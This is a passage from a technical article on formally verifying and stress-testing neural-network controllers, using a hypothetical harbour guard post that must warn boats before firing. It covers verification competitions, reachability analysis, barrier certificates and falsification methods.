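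The standard way to show that a problem is this hard is to express a known hard problem in its terms. One such problem is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of clauses such as "A or B or not C". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses. In the network, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if A and B are false and C is true, which is the only choice that breaks this clause, and 0 for the other choices. Two more neurons per variable exclude values in between, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all the clause neurons and all these differences zero is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that was always fast would solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

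This result is about the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify. Katz and colleagues often found that after their program had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds settled the rest.

### Collision avoidance for uncrewed aircraft

Their test case, ACAS Xu, has been a standard benchmark ever since. It tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn in either direction.

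Testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks because a fault could lie between the tested points. Their verifier, Reluplex, checked ten properties. Two of them concern an intruder directly ahead, and Reluplex proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in that situation. Proving a property about distant, slower intruders took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four.

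A related property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. According to Katz and colleagues, these were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get advice to keep turning. A person who understood the system had to recognise that the requirement was wrong.

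Verification that once took hours now takes seconds. In the latest verification competition, three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination. All three proved the property in the same 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT, the tool from the French research institute CEA-List, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 combinations.

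### The 2026 competition

Verification researchers have held this competition, VNN-COMP, every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of one network, one property and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, with alpha-beta-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranked 13 tools, with alpha-beta-CROWN first again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. It answered one of the other instances incorrectly. The remaining 208 were timeouts, crashes or inconclusive results, which the scoring does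 not separate.

A newcomer called Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 instances. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

The winner's results on a few benchmarks show what makes a problem hard:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | All states within set limits | 12 of 12 |
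| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of 1/255 to each pixel value | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to a photo | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of whether tools can verify it. The winning tool solved every instance for a network of 138 million parameters, but only about six in ten for transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Transformers contain nonlinear operations besides ReLU, and the benchmark's makers had already removed the easy instances. For a guard post that senses only a few quantities, the most encouraging row is the safety certificates, where the tools finish even though the input set is the entire range of states,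 but those networks have at most six inputs.

Some properties remain undecided even with a generous time limit. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers trained in ways meant to make proofs easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out. The rate for one of the classifiers was 14%.

### Rounding errors and wrong answers

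The hand calculation above used exact numbers, but computers round. Rounding can affect both the verifier's arithmetic and the network's behaviour in use. Katz and colleagues accepted the first risk because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. These checks increased confidence in the results, but they did not guarantee that every property reported as proved was true, so the verifier was not sound.

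The second problem appeared in the 2025 competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. They scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, so more claimed proofs counted as wrong. Incorrect results rose from 2 to 20 for the tool CORA and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox. SobolBox samples the network's behaviour, so its "proved" answers were never strict proofs.

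If the organisers loosen a property slightly to allow a tolerance, one tool can correctly prove the original version while another correctly refutes the loosened one. Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rules for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases will still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

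An engineer can avoid most borderline cases by proving a stricter bound than necessary. The guard post's margin never rises above −0.1, and any rounding error in a network of two neurons is far smaller than 0.1. For a larger network, the engineer could require m to stay below −0.01 instead of below zero. If developers later store the weights with fewer digits to fit a cheaper chip, and this could change m by more than 0.01, the new network needs its own proof.

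Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In 2026 NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect results and nnenum gave 58, while alpha-beta-CROWN gave one and Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. False proofs are more dangerous and harder to catch. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network once, but a false proof can be detected only if someone else finds a counterexample or already knows the answer. The competition includes two benchmarks designed to catch false proofs. One consists of 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, and the other has counterexamples placed where the usual searches tend to miss them.

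Elsewhere a false proof could easily go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while the winner proved 123. ACT may be better at these, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and the makers of this one had removed most of the images with counterexamples, which could have exposed false proofs. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. Until then, an authority that accepts a proof is also trusting the tool that produced it, so it would be sensible to ask for the same result from a second tool built by other people.

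### Small pixel changes and new kinds of boat

Speed and time are easy to put into ranges, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a boat. If the guard post uses a camera, researchers therefore usually prove a weaker property called local robustness. They take one photo, x₀, whose correct label they know, and choose a small number ε. The verifier must then prove that the network gives the same label to every image x in which each pixel value differs from the corresponding value in x₀ by at most ε.

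Typical values of ε are 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, where 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes, including ships. A network trained for ε = 2/255 labelled 83.5% of the photos correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier could also prove that the correct label was stable. The same design trained for 8/255, to protect against larger changes, labelled only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

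These proofs are useful against sensor noise and against an attacker who can alter each pixel only slightly, but they do not cover a new kind of boat. Suppose engineers have 10,000 photos of fishing boats and patrol craft, with a proof for each. A low, half-submerged boat of a type that appears in none of them will differ from every photo by far more than two brightness steps in a great many pixels, so it lies outside all 10,000 certified input sets. A familiar fishing boat that has turned a few degrees most likely lies outside them too. One competition benchmark deals with camera movement, and the winner solved 99 of its 100 instances. However, the benchmark's input sets allow only for shifts on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees, and a camera on a harbour mast moves much further than that in a light wind.

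Increasing ε does not solve this, because the pixel-by-pixel distance between two pictures is a bad measure of whether they show the same thing. If ε is large enough for the set around a picture of a fishing boat to include pictures of other boats, the set will eventually include a picture of an attack craft. The property would then require the network to give the fishing boat and the attack craft the same label, and a good network ought to fail it.

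Another benchmark replaces pixel distance with a learned model of how images change. A trained network, the generator, takes a picture of a handwritten digit and a short code, and produces the same digit slanted sideways. The generator is joined to a second network that reads digits, and the two are treated as one. The verifier's input set is a range of codes around a typical slant. The property holds if the second network reads the digit correctly for every code in the range. A slant can change many pixels from black to white, which no small ε would allow. Six tools solved all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples, on networks of up to 855,000 parameters.

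For the guard post, engineers could train a similar generator on fog or spray and prove that the network still recognises a given boat throughout a range of fog. This would be much more useful than a proof about brightness steps, but it would cover only the fog that the generator can produce, which depends on its training data. If real fog in the harbour looks different, the proof does not apply. It also does not apply to a hull shape missing from the generator's training data, because no code in the range will produce it.

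## Proving a property of the whole system over time

The guard post can break the last-resort constraint even if each of its decisions looks acceptable on its own, for instance by waiting until it is too late to warn the boat. A proof therefore has to cover the closed loop of policy, weapon and boat, in which each action changes the policy's next input.

### The closed loop as an equation

The analysis starts from a state, a list of numbers that contains everything needed to work out what can happen next. A simple model of the guard post needs only two numbers, the boat's distance p in metres and the time c in seconds since the post began a warning. Until a warning begins, c is zero. The policy receives both numbers as inputs.

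Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a system as:

next(x) = { x + (F(x) + B u(x) + ε) δ, for every ε in E }

Here x is the state, F(x) is the rate at which it changes by itself, u(x) is the network's output, B describes how that output acts on the state, and δ is the length of the step. E is the set of disturbances ε that the model can't predict but can put limits on. Because each ε leads to a different next state, next(x) is a set of states.

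Suppose the guard post makes one decision per second. The disturbance set can then include the crew's choice of speed, so the boat may approach at any speed from 0 to 20 m/s in each second. In each step, the distance p falls by at most 20 m, and c rises by 1 once a warning is under way.

The reachable set at step t, written Xₜ, contains every state the system could be in after t steps, given all the allowed starting states and disturbances. Akinwande and colleagues use it to define two properties. The avoid property requires that no Xₜ contain an unsafe state. The reach property requires that, from every starting state, the system be certain to be inside a goal set at some step before the time limit.

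The guard post mainly needs the avoid property. Its unsafe states include any in which it fires on a boat before a warning has run for 12 seconds, or in which a boat reaches the keep-out line before a warning has run that long. The second condition prevents the post from delaying a warning until it is useless. A reach property might require the post to complete a warning to every boat within a minute of detection, but a boat that stops at 390 m doesn't need a warning.

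### Computing the reachable set

A tool cannot simulate infinitely many boats one at a time, so it tracks a simple shape that contains all their states. The shape usually starts as a box, which is one range for each number in the state. At each step, the tool bounds the network's output over the whole box, using the same bound propagation that verifiers use on a network alone. It then applies the physics and the disturbances to everything in the box and computes a new box that contains the results. If the new box contains no unsafe state, the tool moves on to the next step.

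Suppose the policy warns every boat at its first decision. The sensors detect a boat at 400 m and the decision comes up to a second later, so the first box has p from 380 to 400 and c = 0. After one step, p lies between 360 and 400 and c = 1. After 12 steps, p lies between 140 and 400 and c = 12, so every warning has finished with at least 40 m to spare. If the tool can also show that the network never fires on any state in these boxes, it has proved the avoid property for this stretch of time.

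The boxes are over-approximations, which means they contain every state the system can reach and usually some it can't. If the boxes contain no unsafe state, the proof is sound. If they do contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the real system may never reach that state.

### Why the errors grow

Each box is the starting point for the next, so the excess accumulates. One cause is that a tool may not track how the network's output depends on the state. Suppose the post's gun points up to 4 degrees to either side of its target, and at each step the network corrects half the error. The true error is at most 2 degrees after one step, 1 after two, and about 0.004 after ten. A tool that bounds the network separately uses only the range of the error, −4 to 4, and the range of the correction, −2 to 2. It must therefore allow for a correction in the wrong direction, which widens the error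 range to −6 to 6. After ten steps, the range extends more than 230 degrees to either side.

Another cause is the shape of the box. If the physics rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, an upright box around it must be about 1.4 times as wide. After eight such steps, the real square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

Tools limit the growth of error by using more flexible shapes to bound the system's possible states. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) uses Taylor models, which describe each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. The polynomial preserves the link between the state and the response to it. The intervals still grow, particularly under multiplication. If two quantities are each at most 10 in size, each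 with an error of up to 0.1, their product has an error of up to 10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.01.

A tool can also divide the starting states into smaller boxes and follow each one separately. This works, but each extra variable multiplies the number of boxes.

### Removing the time limit

A proof that covers 15 seconds is enough for a boat that comes straight in at 20 m/s, but not for one that loiters at 380 m for an hour before approaching. Adding more steps extends the period covered, but that period is still finite, so a proof without a time limit needs a different argument.

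An invariant set is a set of states that the system can't leave. If it contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, the system is safe forever. Some tools find such a set during an ordinary reachability computation, when the states reachable at one step all lie within those reachable at the step before.

A barrier certificate is a function that marks the edge of such a set. It is at least zero on every starting state and negative on every unsafe one, and no step can take it from one side of zero to the other. The technique is mainly used for systems in continuous time, where *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) lists it as an alternative to invariants that work step by step. The guard post's timing has a barrier simple enough to check by hand:

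b = p − 100 − 20(12 − c), for c up to 12

The quantity b is the boat's distance from the line minus the furthest it could travel before the warning finishes. During a warning, p falls by at most 20 each second, while the rise in c adds exactly 20 to b, so b never decreases. If b is at least zero when the warning begins, it is still at least zero when c reaches 12. At that point b = p − 100, so the boat is still outside the line, regardless of how its crew used the throttle.

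When c = 0, b is at least zero only if the boat is at least 340 m away, so the warning has to begin before the boat gets any closer than that. A boat covers up to 20 m between decisions, so the policy must warn any unwarned boat that it finds between 340 and 360 m. It must also never fire while c is below 12. Both conditions concern single decisions, and a verifier can prove them for the network alone. The barrier then extends the proof to encounters of any length.

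The calculation corrects the earlier deadline for a warning, 300/v − 12 seconds after detection, which assumed that boats keep a constant speed. For a boat moving at 10 m/s, that formula lets the post wait 18 seconds, until the boat is at 220 m. If the boat then speeds up to 20 m/s, it reaches the line in 6 seconds, halfway through the 12-second warning.

The rule that a warning expires after 60 seconds also creates a conflict. A boat could stop at 300 m until its warning expired and then reach the line in 10 seconds, too soon for a new warning to work. The post would have to repeat the warning every 48 seconds, so that each new one has run for 12 seconds when the old one expires.

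Barriers are rarely as easy to find as the guard post's, which came from a simple argument about distance in a model with two variables and no curved motion. For more complicated systems, engineers often train a second neural network to act as the barrier and then have to verify that network too.

### Boats faster than the bound

The 20 in the barrier is the assumed maximum boat speed in m/s, and the proof fails without that limit. A boat travelling at 30 m/s would reach the line 10 seconds after detection, so even an immediate warning would come 2 seconds too late.

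Retraining can't fix this, because no policy could satisfy the requirement. The duty to act early doesn't apply to boats faster than 25 m/s, and the definition of an unsafe state needs the same exception. A post that may take a second to make its first decision needs 13 seconds in total, which lowers the limit to about 23 m/s. The exception also has to cover speed throughout the encounter, since a crew can accelerate after the warning has begun. The proof no longer guarantees a completed warning for boats that fall under the exception.

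Fog can cause the same failure with an ordinary boat. If the sensors first detect the boat at 300 m and it is moving at 20 m/s, it reaches the line in 10 seconds. The certificate's assumptions should therefore include the detection range as well as the speed bound.

### What the tools can prove

Researchers compare closed-loop tools each year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that has had a category for neural-network controllers since 2019. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) ran five tools on 12 benchmarks. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four of those tools on the same 12 and found that the set of solved problems had hardly changed. The benchmark controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs, far fewer than in networks that verifiers can handle in isolation.

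Akinwande and colleagues built CLIPPER to narrow that gap. It combines all the time steps into one large graph, with a copy of the network and the physics for each step, and propagates linear bounds through it. By default, it computes a new box around the possible states at each step, which is fast. When the boxes are too loose, it expresses later states in terms of the starting state and the disturbances, which preserves the links that boxes lose. It can also split the problem into cases at any point in the graph, for example by the range of a state halfway through the encounter.

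They tested it on discrete-time versions of the ARCH-COMP 2025 problems, in which the physics moves in fixed jumps. CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances, against eight for CORA, the strongest competitor. However, four of the ten have specifications that are false, and there "solved" means only that the tool computed the reachable sets. Of the eight true specifications, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five:

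| System | State variables | Neurons | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Cart stabilised by a rotating weight | 4 | 300 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Simple car driving to a target | 4 | 500 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 192 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
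| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 192 | 50 | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | No proof | No proof |

CLIPPER's advantage is more in coverage than in speed. CORA was faster on the car and the robot, probably because their motion rotates the reachable set and CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes. Most of the looseness in CLIPPER's sets came from the physics, and the network seldom caused difficulty. On the car, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons could switch between on and off at first, and CLIPPER never needed to split a neuron on any benchmark.

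The proofs also assume that the physics is known almost perfectly. Of the six systems CLIPPER certified, only the car has any disturbance, a change in its acceleration of at most 0.0001. The guard post's disturbance set is far larger because a crew can choose any speed up to 20 m/s, although the guard post's physics is much simpler.

Whether a system satisfies a property can depend on how the model treats time. Three tools at ARCH-COMP 2026 proved a property of a pendulum controlled by a network that updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the network as responding continuously and found a violation. The property is also false in the discrete-time version that Akinwande and colleagues used. Someone who approves a weapon therefore needs to know that the model's timing matches the real hardware's.

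The result depends just as much on assumptions about people. In one benchmark, a network advises a pilot on how to avoid another aircraft that flies a fixed course. For one starting rate of descent, CORA proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always follows the advice with a medium acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice. The guard post's 12 seconds is a similar assumption about how quickly a crew responds.

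### When the post can only estimate the state

So far the policy has used the boat's true distance. A real post has only a measurement, and if its error can be up to 10 m, the policy should warn at a measured distance of 370 m instead of 360 m. The boat was then at least 360 m away at the decision before the warning, so it can't be closer than 340 m when the warning is given. A slightly larger margin is enough for this simple model, but when a policy steers a vehicle, measurement errors affect the vehicle's movements and can build up.

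Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) study such vehicles in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. Their method divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from the end of the time period. For each grid point, it computes how close the system would come to failure if every disturbance and measurement error were as harmful as possible. A positive value means the state is safe. Since the method doesn't enclose moving sets in boxes, it avoids the wrapping effect. On a simulated rover, the set-based tool NNV marked 1.9 to 3.2 times as large a region unsafe as their method did, and the ratio grew with the length of the period.

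One study's main example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s, using a neural network to estimate its position and heading from a wing-mounted camera. The study measures the network's errors on simulated runway images and assumes that future errors stay within chosen bounds, without analysing the network itself. If the bounds cover 99.68% of the measured errors, the aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. It can leave the runway under the same controller when the bounds cover 99.7%, although other steering settings remain safe.

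The 99.68% applies to each image, not to a whole run. If the camera took ten images a second and their errors were independent, nearly half of all 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the bounds. The proof wouldn't cover those runs, though one such error might well do no harm. The bounds come from the test images, so they may also be too narrow for a runway in weather those images don't show.

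Simulation is a poor substitute for the worst-case calculation. For the rover, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid point and still missed many unsafe states that their method found. The drawback of their method is the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points, and the quadrotor's 12 variables would need 10²⁴.

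### Repairing a policy that fails

If a proof fails because the policy is really unsafe, blocking the last bad action usually comes too late. Suppose the guard post hasn't warned a boat that is now at 330 m. At 20 m/s the boat will reach the line in 11.5 seconds, which is too little time to complete a warning. This state is in the losing set, the states from which failure is unavoidable if the disturbances are bad enough. A repair has to change what the policy does before the system enters that set, while the boat is still at least 340 m away.

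*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a tool that automates this search. It computes reachable sets forwards until one of them could lead to an unsafe state, then looks for a different action at that step. If no action works, it moves back one step and looks for a safe sequence that is one step longer. Because the policy can give only one action for each small region of the state space, a solver then looks for actions that satisfy all the repairs together. Finally, the tool recomputes the reachable sets from the earliest step that the changes affect.

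In a cruise-control test, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved that they would stay safe indefinitely. With the losing set known in advance, this took about 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's responses. Two other methods, which retrained controllers on failures found by a verifier, also produced safety proofs, but they took 25 and 1,760 seconds on average and changed 97% and 48% of the responses, respectively. When only the collision states were known and full braking was the only alternative action it could try, ReachECO took about 19 seconds. Under the same conditions, ordinary retraining never produced a controller that was safe in every simulation.

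Another controller, for a small car, had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the attempt to prove it safe failed. ReachECO made it provable in 42 seconds by changing its action in 39 regions, some of which the simulations almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those regions held rare failures or only looked dangerous because the reachable sets were too large. For a guard post, some unnecessary repairs might be acceptable if they make it warn earlier, but less so if they make it disable boats that pose no threat.

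The method works on controllers that divide the state space into cells with one fixed action each, and Kresse and colleagues have tried it only on systems with few variables. Its proofs also depend on the model's assumptions. In the cruise-control test, the car in front always keeps a constant speed, so the proof has no time limit but doesn't apply if the car in front brakes.

### Cameras, several boats and opponents

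A camera adds thousands of inputs, and no equation gives the exact picture that a boat at 300 m will produce. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency-braking system that replaces the camera with a trained image generator. Earlier work had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe, some using only the physics of braking, and left 2,752 undecided. The test scenario had one stopped obstacle on the road, and the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

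The state grows with the number of boats. Describing a boat that can steer takes two numbers for position, two for velocity and one for its warning clock. Three such boats take 15 numbers, more than any system in ARCH-COMP, and the post may also have to decide which boat to warn first.

A reachability proof can include an opponent without predicting what they will do. The guard post's barrier covers crews that zigzag, stop or accelerate at the worst possible moment, as long as they stay below 20 m/s. But the proof does depend on listing everything an opponent might do, which is difficult. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) name modelling an unpredictable physical environment as one of the main challenges in verifying autonomous systems, and an enemy has reasons to make that environment even less predictable.

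For example, a slow boat could stop at 200 m and launch a small, fast craft from behind its hull. At 20 m/s, the craft would reach the line in 5 seconds without exceeding the speed bound. Engineers could add this case to the model, but then no policy could complete a warning in time. If they leave it out, the proof covers only harbours where every boat first appears at 400 m.

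## Searching for situations in which the policy breaks the constraint

Both kinds of proof need a network and a physical model simple enough for a tool to bound. If either is too complex, engineers can still run the policy in a simulator and look for an encounter in which it breaks the constraint. If violations are rare, most randomly chosen encounters will reveal little, so falsification automates the search and uses the result of each run to choose the next one. One violation refutes the claim that the policy obeys the constraint in that simulator, and anyone can replay the run to check it.

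### Turning a rule into a score

The search needs more than a pass or a fail, because it has to know whether one passing run came closer to failing than another. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain the usual solution with a simulated car that has an automatic gearbox. The car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds:

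□[0,20] ( speed ≤ 120 )

The score, which engineers call robustness, is 120 minus the highest speed in that period. A pattern of pedal use that takes the car to 119.6 scores about +0.4, and one that takes it to 120.2 scores about −0.2, which is a violation. A pass-or-fail test would treat the first pattern the same as leaving the car parked, because both pass.

Longer formulas get their scores from a few conversion rules. A comparison scores the gap between its two sides, and "not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. Any rule in temporal logic then gives a single number, positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it doesn't. Falsification becomes a minimisation problem:

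minimise ρ( φ, M(x₀, u) ) over x₀ and u

Here φ is the rule, ρ is the score, and M is the simulator, which turns a starting state x₀ and a series of inputs u into a complete run. The search succeeds as soon as the score drops below zero. For the car, u is the driver's use of the throttle and brake over 50 seconds. The tools simplify this to seven throttle settings and three brake settings at evenly spaced times, so the optimiser adjusts ten numbers.

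The score is calculated by taking minimums and maximums, which give it sharp corners, so methods that follow a slope downhill work badly. Most tools use organised trial and error instead. Mazouni and colleagues describe genetic algorithms, which combine and alter the most promising scenarios, and surrogate models, which predict the score with little computation so that the slow simulator runs only the best candidates.

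A rule about firing is harder to score than a speed limit. If the post must not fire during the first 12 seconds of a warning, each run either contains such a shot or doesn't. Almost every run then gets the same score, so the search can't tell which runs came closer to breaking the rule. Testers can instead measure the margin by which the network's score for "fire" exceeds its score for "hold". A policy that held fire with a margin of −0.02 came closer to shooting than one with a margin of −0.5, so the search can favour boat behaviour that raises the margin. When a rule joins conditions with "or", scoring it may also require comparing a score in metres with one in seconds. Testers then have to choose a common scale, and a bad choice can hide the quantity that matters.

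### A search at the guard post

Suppose developers have trained a new policy for the guard post on boats that keep a steady speed. It warns a boat when the boat, at its current speed, is 14 seconds from the keep-out line. A boat at a steady v m/s is then 14v metres from the line and covers 12v metres during the warning, so it is still 2v metres outside when the warning finishes. Every steady boat up to 20 m/s passes the test, however many of them the developers try. (The example ignores the short delay between decisions.)

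The falsifier may choose two speeds between 0 and 20 m/s, one for the first 20 seconds after detection and one for the rest of the approach. The score is the boat's distance from the line when the warning has run for 12 seconds, and it is negative if the boat has already crossed.

| Run | First speed | Later speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 m/s | 12 m/s | +30 m |
| 2 | 15 m/s | 15 m/s | +30 m |
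| 3 | 12 m/s | 15 m/s | +15 m |
| 4 | 11 m/s | 15 m/s | +1 m |
| 5 | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | −20 m |

Raising the later speed in run 2 made no difference because the warning had finished before the boat changed speed. The search therefore began to lower the first speed, and the score fell. In run 5, the post starts its warning 16 seconds after detection, when the boat is 140 m from the line. Four seconds later, the boat is 100 m away and speeds up. It needs less than 7 seconds to reach the line, but the warning has 8 seconds left.

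Both speeds in run 5 are ordinary, and only the change between them is new to the policy. The barrier calculation would have prevented this failure because it requires a warning while the boat is at least 240 m from the line, whatever its current speed.

A numerical optimiser adjusts inputs such as boat speeds without any information about what they represent. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a language model, which also receives the names of the inputs, the recorded outputs and the moment at which the score was lowest. The model proposes one run at a time, and separate programs simulate and score it. On 14 of 21 benchmark rules, it needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools. On six rules it usually found a violation in the first simulation, before a numerical optimiser would have had any information. The model can use general knowledge, such as what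 a throttle does, to choose which inputs to try. Such knowledge may help less when a fault arose by accident in training and has no common-sense explanation.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

If the boat in run 5 speeds up to 20 m/s instead of 15, the score drops to −60 m. A falsifier that keeps minimising the score will choose that run, but the developers may have more need to see one in which the boat speeds up to only 13 m/s. At that speed the policy already breaks the rule by 4 m, and far more crews might speed up that much.

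Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure. A second learner, trained by reward, controls everything in the simulator that the policy doesn't, such as the crew, the waves and the sensor errors. At each step it chooses a disturbance x and receives log p(x), the logarithm of that disturbance's probability given what has happened so far. A run that ends without a violation brings a large penalty, which is smaller if the run came close. For a run that does end in a violation, the total reward is:

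log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so this total is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The learner maximises it by finding the most likely sequence that leads to a violation. Suppose one crew in 20 speeds up from 10 to 13 m/s and one in 2,000 speeds up from 10 to 20 m/s. If nothing else in either run is unusual, the rewards are about −3.0 and −7.6, so the learner chooses the smaller change of speed.

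The result of the search depends on p, which someone has to estimate. If the estimate comes from harbour logs, a manoeuvre that never appears in them gets a probability near zero, and the search will tend to avoid it. p is also of very little use for predicting what an attacker will do, because a crew that knows which manoeuvre works will use it every time.

Mazouni and colleagues review two methods for testing driving software, DeepCollision and MORLOT. Both train a learner to change the surroundings while the simulated car is moving. DeepCollision rewards its learner for raising the estimated chance of a collision, and MORLOT rewards its learner for bringing the car closer to violating any of several safety requirements. Since neither reward measures how realistic the situation is, the developers had to add handwritten rules, for example to stop the weather from changing too quickly. DeepCollision's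 traffic sometimes became chaotic when the learner acted too often.

Even a realistic violation may not be the policy's fault. For example, no policy could handle a boat at 30 m/s. One way to confirm a fault is to show that another policy would have done better. The review also describes a method that takes less work because testers don't need a better policy. They compare the scenario with an easier version of itself. If the post deals correctly with a boat at 18 m/s but fails when the same boat makes the same approach at 12 m/s, the policy has a fault.

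### Boundaries, random settings and altered scenes

Some searches try to map the boundary between passing and failing cases. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook recommends looking for regions where a model's output changes rapidly and using them to decide where to run real-world tests. In the guard-post example, a boat that starts at 10 m/s defeats the post if it speeds up to more than 12.5 m/s. One that starts at 11 m/s has to exceed about 15.2 m/s, and one that starts at 12 m/s would have to exceed 20 m/s. A few trials on the water near these values would be more informative than hundreds at steady speeds.

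Domain randomisation began as a training method, in which a program varies the simulated conditions so that the policy doesn't depend on any one setting. Testers also use it, and can vary both the surroundings, such as light, weather and terrain, and the system itself, through sensor noise or weaker motors. According to the guidebook, choosing realistic ranges takes expertise. The choice of which quantities to vary matters just as much. If testers give each boat a random speed that stays fixed during the run, the new guard-post policy passes all of a million runs. If they draw the first and later speeds separately, each uniformly between 0 and 20 m/s, it fails about 12% of the time.

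Testers can also change one thing in a recorded scene. Two of the tools that Mazouni and colleagues review, DeepTest and DeepRoad, add rain or fog to driving images and check whether the network's output stays the same. Testers then don't have to decide the right answer for every new image, but they have to assume that the change doesn't alter it. For a weapon, that assumption can be false. If the fog is thick enough to hide a crew's raised hands, the weapon should become less likely to fire.

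### Opponents that learn

An attacker can study a policy's responses and adjust to them, so testers may need an opponent that also learns. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent to play the board game Go against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It had learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

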